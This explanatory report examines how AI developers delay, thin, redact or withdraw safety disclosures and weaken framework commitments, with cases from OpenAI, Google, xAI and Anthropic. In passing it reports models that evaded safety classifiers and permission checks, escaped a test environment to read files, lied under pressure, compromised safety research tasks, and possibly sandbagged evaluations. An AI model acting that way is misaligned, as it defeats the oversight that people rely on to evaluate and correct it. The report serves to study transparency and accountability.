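# What it signals when an AI developer stops publishing a safety disclosure

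## What developers publish about safety, and what counts as withdrawing it

A safety disclosure is a public document in which an AI developer describes what dangers its models might pose, how it tested for them and what it does to contain them. Some come out with a new model, some set standing policy on severe risks, and some assess everything a company is running at a given date. Developers began publishing them voluntarily. California and the European Union now have rules that cover parts of the practice, but much of it still depends on promises and habit.

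A company that publishes safety information out of habit can stop doing so. It may release a report weeks after the model, shorten it, or never publish it, and it may remove a promise from a policy. Withdrawal here means any such step back in disclosure. To interpret a withdrawal, readers need to know what the documents normally contain and what developers committed to publish.

### The documents

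A model report, which companies call a model card or a system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has tighter safeguards. The card covers topics ranging from help with biological weapons to coding scores.

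A good card lets readers check the developer's verdict against a stated threshold. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and it reports 0.81 and 0.87. Its card also names the version of the model that took each test, which matters because a version without safeguards shows more of what the model can do than one that refuses. The card reports unflattering results too, including that the new model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment.

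The card includes a small example of why continuity matters. Anthropic had updated a virology quiz and reported two older models' scores on both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and they probably aren't, but a reader with only one set of scores could not have judged that.

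A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It sets out what the developer will test, which results count as dangerous, and what the developer will do in response. Developers usually define dangerous results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework. Nine of the frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and all twelve had some provision for updating the policy.

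Not every statement in a safety framework is a commitment, so anyone claiming that a developer dropped a commitment must first show that it made one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, lists each threshold in a table with the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry column unilaterally. The policy also requires a "roadmap" of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

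A risk report assesses the risk from a developer's models as a whole, not from one release. Anthropic made these reports a requirement in February 2026, in the third version of its policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, divides its case on sabotage by AI systems into separate claims, including what to expect given experience with earlier models and what tests of the models' behaviour found, so that critics can challenge one claim at a time. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August edition ran to 186 pages, and editions appear three to six months apart. A card then only needs to explain how the new model changes the latest overall assessment. A topic that shrinks in the card may therefore have moved to the risk report rather than been withdrawn.

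### Why outsiders depend on them

Developers write these documents about themselves, largely from their own tests. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Some would be hard to run anywhere else because they need the company's internal logs or copies of the model without safeguards. For example, Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks off, but nobody without the logs can recompute that figure.

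Outsiders may not know that a model exists. According to SiliconANGLE, the August risk report revealed that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Mythos 5. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that policymakers and the public can't see enough to measure the risks of models used inside the laboratories. They add that a disclosure gives others a record for checking the developer's later claims and conduct. When a developer withdraws a disclosure, outsiders therefore lose both that document and a recent record to compare with the next one.

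Independent checks exist, mostly with the company's cooperation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of the February risk report, drew partly on material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the earlier document. METR also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Such checks are still exceptions. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but observed that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the August edition mildly reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

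### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The sixth is the origin of the expectation that a report will come with each major model. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the signatories "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

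- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it is responsible to disclose them
- significant limitations in performance that bear on appropriate use
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for release

The first commitment adds that companies will disclose their safety and red-teaming procedures in the same reports. (Red-teaming is testing by people who try to make the system fail.)

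This commitment is fairly specific about what a report should contain, but it sets no deadline and does not define "significant". Its scope is also narrow. In July 2023, the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. If a company released its strongest model yet, but a rival's was already slightly stronger, the September wording would call for a report and the July wording would not. Neither wording covers a cheaper model that is weaker than its maker's flagship.

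The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody rescinded the commitments. Nobody created a mechanism to monitor them either. The researchers scored sixteen signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

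The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, are also voluntary. Sixteen companies signed at the start, according to the UK government, including firms from China and the Middle East. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains several separate duties to publish. Signatories undertook to:

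- publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025
- announce publicly, with reasons, any change in their approach to meeting the commitments
- be publicly transparent about how they implement the commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society
- explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part, if at all, in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its framework

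They also affirmed a list of current best practices, which includes publicly reporting capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. A company that withholds details from the public should still share them with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate". In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) discusses who should receive what.

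The Seoul text's exception for risk and commercial secrets depends on weighing the harms of disclosure against its benefits, which an outsider can't do without seeing the withheld material. The text also provides for changes to policies, so a company that weakens its framework still keeps its promise on disclosure if it explains why, but not if it makes the change quietly.

### Six forms of withdrawal

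A report is late when it appears after the model is in public use. Readers then learn of a danger only after they have been exposed to it. The White House text gives no date, so how late is too late depends on the developer's usual practice. Anthropic says it publishes a card with each release, so even a week's delay would depart from its practice.

Thinning is harder to judge. The developer still publishes its report on time, but with fewer tests than before or with verdicts in place of numbers. Sometimes the cut is reasonable, because tests become outdated. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic announced that it intends to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that the scores are a good guide to whether the designs would work biologically. Future cards will have one fewer test, but readers know the reason in advance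 and can dispute it.

A missing report is one the developer never publishes. On launch day it looks the same as a late one, so anyone counting missing reports has to choose a cut-off date and justify it.

Redaction removes passages from a document that the developer does publish. Anthropic's policy allows it for sensitive details, such as training methods and the organisations the company works with. Readers can't tell redaction from thinning unless the document shows where text was removed. In its pilot assessment, METR stated that no redacted information from the companies had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Readers who trust METR then know roughly how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted text.

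A developer can also weaken or remove a commitment, for instance by raising a threshold or changing "we will" to "we aim to". An edit is a material change if it alters what the commitment binds the developer to do. Revision alone does little to show that a commitment has been weakened. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, and some revisions add duties. According to a dated note by Anthropic, a revision in April 2026 authorised the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in its governance, to request external review of risk reports.

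The last form is the unannounced edit, in which the developer changes a published text without telling readers. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 appeared on 9 June and had a dated changelog two days later. The changelog lists corrections to everything from American spelling to the card's earlier description of certain safeguards. If Anthropic had made these corrections without notice, only someone with a saved copy of the first version could have listed them.

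### Four baselines

Each of these forms implies a comparison with a baseline. Calling a report "late" implies that it was expected earlier, and calling it "missing" implies that someone had grounds to expect it. The four baselines in common use are the developer's past practice, its promises, its peers' practice, and the law.

Larkspur, an invented company, has published a card on launch day for every model it has released, large or small. It now releases Larkspur Mini, a cheap model weaker than its flagship, without a card. Judged by the company's past practice, this is plainly a withdrawal. It also sets Larkspur apart from its three main rivals, which all publish cards for their small models. But Larkspur has broken no promise, because its only one is the White House commitment in its September 2023 wording, which applies to models stronger than the company's own best. Nor has it broken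 the law where it operates, which requires reports only for models trained with more computation than Mini was. A journalist could therefore accurately write that Larkspur had stopped publishing safety reports for small models, even though the company had met every obligation.

None of the baselines is reliable on its own. Past practice is the easiest to check, but it sets the highest standard for the companies that used to disclose most and none for a company that never disclosed. A promise is useful only if its wording is specific enough to show when it has been broken. The peer baseline misses a cutback that every developer makes in the same year, because nobody falls below the norm. Legal duties, such as those in California's SB 53 or the obligations that the EU Code of Practice helps companies meet, are firmer, but they set a minimum, and a developer may disclose much less than before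 and still meet it.

### Silence that isn't withdrawal, and safety that isn't disclosure

Some companies have never published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six that agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not published one at the time of writing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These companies have not kept their promise, but they have withdrawn nothing, because they had no earlier document to step back from. A company that neither published nor promised a framework can fall short only of its peers or the law. Never publishing deserves criticism too, but it differs from stopping, which is a decision about a document the developer already knew how to produce.

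Disclosure is also distinct from the safety work it describes, because a company can keep running every test but stop publishing the results. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when scoring companies on how well they protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe its defences. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish the relevant information.

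A safeguard can also fail while disclosure works. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that the filters described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* had been off for eleven months. In the same report, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". Leaving out the episode would have made Anthropic's published record look better while telling readers less.

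## Model reports that came late, shrank or never appeared

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic have each released a model whose safety report was late, missing or less detailed than readers had reason to expect. Usually the company eventually published something and explained the gap, so readers can compare the explanation with what the company had promised and what it did next.

| Model | First release | Report | Gap |
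|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | System card, 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | n/a |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | None of its own; Gemini 3.1 Pro's card came a week later | 7 days |
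| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (announced; selected users first) | Safety and security report, October 2026 | About two weeks |

### The launches of 2025

Deep Research is an OpenAI agent that browses the web and writes up what it finds. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers of its most expensive plan and published the system card three weeks later, as it extended the agent to cheaper plans. Delaying a report until wider release still exposes early users to risk, even if a company can argue that there are few of them. Here they were ordinary paying customers, and an agent that reads arbitrary web pages has its own risks, such as following instructions that someone has hidden in a page.

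The delay in publishing the Deep Research card broke no deadline, because the White House commitment has none. The card was also fairly prompt by OpenAI's past practice, since the company released GPT-4o in May 2024 and did not publish that model's card until August.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caused a bigger dispute. Google had published a long technical report on Gemini 1.5 a year earlier, but it made 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card. Two weeks after the launch, Fortune (2025) called this an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government and international bodies. Google had also not answered direct questions about whether it had submitted the model to American or British government evaluators. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market that way.

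Google's explanation was that the release was only a preview. According to the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company planned one detailed technical report per model family, with the next due after the 2.5 series became generally available. General availability came in June, almost three months after the public could first use the model.

Developers choose which releases to call a "preview", and the White House commitment refers to public releases without exempting trial versions. Google also weakened its own explanation by publishing a card while the model was still in preview. Preview status is a reason to treat early results as provisional, because the finished model may behave differently, but Google already allows for this by stating that it may update its cards with new evaluations.

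The first version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was six pages long, which critics called meagre. Google said it was inaccurate to accuse it of breaking its commitments. It can defend the card's timing and length, because the White House commitments set neither a deadline nor a minimum length. It is harder for Google to argue that the commitments didn't cover 2.5 Pro, since it described the model in the card as its most advanced for complex tasks. The commitments also call for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and six pages of what Google calls "essential information" leave little room for those.

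During that argument, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would publish no system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had published a card in February for its previous general-purpose model, GPT-4.5.

Whether OpenAI owed a report for GPT-4.1 depends on how one reads the White House text of July 2023, which limits the commitment to models more powerful than those on the market, including GPT-4. If that means the market at the time of each new release, GPT-4.1 falls outside the commitment, because stronger models were already available. If it means the market in July 2023, the commitment covers GPT-4.1 and nearly every major model since. OpenAI's reason is therefore a defensible reading of the promise.

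The explanation is weaker as an account of risk. A cheap model may reach more people than the flagship, and one that trails in general reasoning may still be strong in a particular skill (OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 largely for coding). If GPT-4.1 was less dangerous than its predecessors, a page of scores on the usual dangerous-capability tests would have shown it. Without those scores, readers had to accept the same classification that excused OpenAI from publishing. The web page of safety scores that OpenAI opened in May 2025 helped somewhat, but it covered matters such as refusals and factual errors, not dangerous capabilities.

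xAI released Grok 4 that July with no safety report. It had published no system card for Grok 3 either, so the omission departed from its peers' practice more than from its own. xAI was not a party to the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul ones, whose list of best practices includes publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations. No stated reason for the gap is known.

xAI's (2025) model card, dated 20 August, contains information that would have been useful to users in July. xAI was most concerned about biology, where it found that Grok 4's abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". It also found strong chemistry capabilities. Grok 4 showed much greater hacking knowledge than earlier xAI models, although third-party testing found it less able than a human professional to carry out an attack from start to finish. xAI did not test radiological or nuclear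 capabilities.

A late card can also describe a different product from the one people first used. In its August card for Grok 4, xAI writes that "as of this writing" it has added a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, to reduce many of the undesirable behaviours it assessed. Readers can't tell from this which of the August safeguards were in place at launch. xAI published the card for its next fast model, Grok 4 Fast, on the day of release, 19 September 2025. In that card, xAI (2025) states that it ran its evaluations before release, on a near-final version. The company was evidently able to publish a same-day report two months after it released Grok 4 without one.

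### An old evaluation for a new Deep Think

Google's next contested release, on 12 February 2026, was an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini that spends longer reasoning about a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

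The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google said it had run additional safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

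Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Deep Think gets more reasoning time than the standard model, which could account for part of the jump in its score.

Google's two answers are a problem even if the inference is wrong. If the old evaluations were enough, Google had no need to run more, and if it did run more, it chose not to publish the results for the updated system. Google may still have kept its word, because in that passage of the framework it promised to evaluate, not to publish. But readers learned nothing more about whether the update had made Gemini more dangerous.

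An old report can cover a variant of the same model, since repeating hundreds of pages for every small update would help nobody. To rely on one, the developer needs to identify the version it tested and give some evidence that the update hasn't changed the dangerous capabilities much. Version 3 of Google's framework lists detecting dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle" as a core component of such policies. After a jump of more than fifty points on a reasoning benchmark, a spokesperson's assurance was not enough evidence to justify relying on an old evaluation.

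### Why page counts mislead

By the summer of 2026, people were comparing developers by the length of their reports. A July comparison listed 319 pages for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 card, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card and 26 for Google's Gemini 3 card. Differences this large suggest that the companies disclose very different amounts, but they are a poor guide to which company is cutting back on disclosure.

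Report lengths are hard to compare, partly because it is unclear what to count. Anthropic's card covers two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company's cards cover much besides severe risks. Google has a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report under its safety framework, so the total depends on which documents the reader includes. Length can also fall for harmless reasons. Anthropic's September card for the 5.1 models had 200-odd pages, fewer than its June card, but by then the company had published a long risk report covering its models as a whole.

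A very long system card can still omit details that earlier cards included. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, test material that has got into a model's training data.

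Contamination, where a model has seen test material in training, makes a score less reliable. A model that has seen the answers to a coding benchmark will look more able than it is, and one that has seen a test of behaviour may have learned what the testers hope to see. Without details about contamination, readers have less basis for deciding whether to believe a score.

CAISS judged that, even after the cut, Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did. A ranking of companies would therefore not show that the card was a step back from Anthropic's own practice. Neither would a page count, in which Anthropic came first by a wide margin.

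CAISS also objected to how Anthropic presented a result that it did publish. The UK AI Safety Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Anthropic included the finding in the card, but CAISS says it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Anyone who reads far enough will find the result, so this isn't withdrawal. But a company can put bad news deep in a 319-page document, and most readers will see only the summary.

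Length doesn't make results easier to check, either. CAISS found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores in the card, because the scores depend on Anthropic's internal testing tools, very large computing budgets or settings that the company doesn't offer to customers. It found similar practices across the industry. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders couldn't test the two models at all, because Anthropic had shut them down for every user to comply with an emergency US export-control directive. That left the card as the main public evidence about them.

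Comparing reports item by item is more informative than comparing their length. For each test in the last report, a reader can check whether the developer ran it again on a comparable version of the model, used the same threshold and published the number. By that standard, a 77-page card that repeats every important test can be a fuller disclosure than a 300-page card that drops a few.

### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

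In October 2026 Google published a report on Gemini 4 Argon that was far more extensive than those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had announced the model on 30 September and described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". The safety material followed on 13 October with Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

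Before then, Google gave the model to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Google said that Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Counting from this first outside use, the safety material came about two weeks late. But vetted security specialists are a much better case for a limited release than Deep Research's paying subscribers were, and the White House commitment covers only public releases.

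The change in content is easiest to see by setting the three Gemini documents side by side:

- The Gemini 2.5 Pro card of spring 2025 was a short summary of known limitations, mitigations and safety performance, with the detailed report to come later.
- In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google assessed the model against what it calls Critical Capability Levels, its version of capability thresholds. The report covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an "exploratory" approach to misalignment.
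- Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages. It covers those same areas and adds, among other things, tests of how well the safeguards resist attack and a long assessment of loss of control.

The part on loss of control (models acting against their operators' wishes) runs from page 63 to at least page 92, making it longer than the 26 pages in July's count for Gemini 3. Page counts are a crude measure, but the subject headings changed too. Misalignment went from an exploratory exercise to an assessment with its own threat models, a list of key assumptions, and a section on whether Argon cheats at tasks or oversteps its instructions.

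The report also makes Google's reasoning much easier to challenge than the six-page card of 2025 did, which is useful in a safety report. For each type of misuse, it describes how harm might occur, how the model compares with the threshold, any independent external testing, and Google's conclusion. The weapons chapter also discusses whether Argon might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A critic can accept the test scores and still dispute the threat model, or the reverse.

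California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Google may have written a fuller report partly because regulators now expected one. The motive makes little difference to a reader of that report, but it matters more for predicting the next one, because a company that is legally required to publish has less freedom to stop.

Google announced its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, soon afterwards, on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. Developers, businesses and consumers got access on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether Google has given Carbon, or the later Gemini 4 models, a safety report on the scale of Argon's. Argon's report could not replace one on Carbon, because Google claims Carbon is more capable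 in areas where a new evaluation would matter, such as hacking. Argon's report is a good example, but it will not be part of an established practice until Google has done the same for a stronger model.

### What Anthropic withheld from METR's readers

One heading in the Argon report is "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that AI was not greatly speeding up Google's AI research as a whole. In November the evaluator METR reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic, and published it without most of the evidence it was based on.

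The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was far from certain, and said it would not have been surprised by a result nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

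Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment shows which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In its pilot assessment of four companies that spring, METR had been able to say that little of importance was missing.

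Readers can still see a benchmark trend, which METR put at 1.9 times the earlier rate, though other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. They can also see informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR considered the polls very loose evidence. The redactions removed much of what METR relied on and left some of the weakest evidence visible. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might reach a different figure from the same material.

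Outside reviewers who can read an unredacted report can judge whether its evidence supports its conclusions, as well as whether the redacted parts are harmless. In March 2026, after reading an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of the automated-research section of the February risk report, writing that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It objected in particular to a staff survey about AI use, because the sample was too small, the questions were coarse, and the survey asked for estimates that people find hard to make accurately.

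The August risk report is the clearest example because the wording of both versions is now known. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

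The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public version was unlikely to reach the second conclusion.

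Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. This is credible for much of the material. A rival that learned where Anthropic's bottlenecks were, or which algorithmic improvements had worked, could save a lot of work, and Anthropic says faster progress elsewhere is among the dangers it worries about. The details are also worth money. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a British parliamentary committee, calls them "highly commercially sensitive" in the same sentence as the risk of accelerating others. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information for either reason, but an outsider can't tell how much of a redaction rests on each.

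The reason fits the August wording much less well. The sentence "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" contains no method that another laboratory could copy. Its publication in November gave competitors no obvious advantage, and it could have appeared in August.

Even METR's access has limits. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Other evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill for access. *Anthropic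 skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Outside testing of that kind had found the sevenfold increase in compromised safety research reported in the Fable 5 card.

On 27 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for METR's full report. White refused in her letter to the committee on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there is a case for not publishing the material but argued that this does not rule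 out showing it to a committee in confidence.

Byrne's distinction is a fair test of the stated reason. The danger of helping competitors justifies keeping the evidence from them. To justify keeping it from legislators too, Anthropic would have to argue that a committee is likely to leak it or that METR's scrutiny is enough. White makes neither argument in the letter. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

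## Safety policies that lost or weakened a promise

A late or missing report leaves readers uninformed about one model, whereas a weakened safety framework affects every later model because it sets out what the developer will test and when it will hold a model back. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks to promise less in some respects. xAI did not change its framework's wording but released a model that appeared to violate it.

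In the table, ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards, and higher numbers mean stricter safeguards. MASK is a benchmark that measures how often a model lies when a prompt pressures it to lie.

| Developer and date | Before | After | How the developer presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | "We have decided not to maintain" this commitment | In the changelog, but not in the summary on its website |
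| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is one of four tracked risks | Three tracked risks, without persuasion | Announced as a "sharper focus" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium" risk | High-risk models allowed with safeguards; "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival is less careful | In the new text |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard explicitly excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Called "a minor revision" |
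| xAI, August 2025 | No deployment of a model that lies more than half the time on MASK | Release of a model that scored 71.9% | No edit; xAI said the rule did not apply |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Announced with a long explanation |

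### OpenAI and persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered four categories of severe risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has three and omits persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for instance to swing an election. The company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

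OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most". A safety researcher outside the company defended it in more detail to Goldman and Kahn, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical attack. Critics replied that the risk was growing. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the increasing persuasive power of language models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if developers demoted risks just as their systems came closer to posing them.

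The researcher's defence is a good reason not to let a persuasion score block a release, but a weaker reason to stop measuring persuasion. Google has since assessed Gemini 3 for harmful manipulation, so some kind of test is feasible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later compliance document, has a heading for "harmful manipulation". Enforcing terms of service may catch a propaganda campaign already running, but it gives readers no advance estimate of how good the model would be at one.

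The clause about rivals drew more anger. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk. Under the new framework it could release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and Goldman and Kahn reported that it would even consider releasing one with "critical" risk if another laboratory had already released something similar. The critic Gary Marcus took this as a sign that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI requires that any such adjustment not raise the overall level of risk. This limits what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the requirement. If every developer had the same clause, each could cite another's release to justify relaxing its own rules.

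The revision also added a promise to publish reports on safeguards alongside those on capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early review, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. The reviewer still thought the framework was not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

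OpenAI announced the new framework openly but left readers to find some of what it had dropped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he said he was happy overall to see the update. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that OpenAI published the framework right before releasing its o3 model. That left outsiders almost no time to object before the new rules applied to a product.

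### Two "minor" changes at Anthropic

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached certain levels of ability, the company would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. It defined the lower safety levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, but promised to define each level before its models reached the one below.

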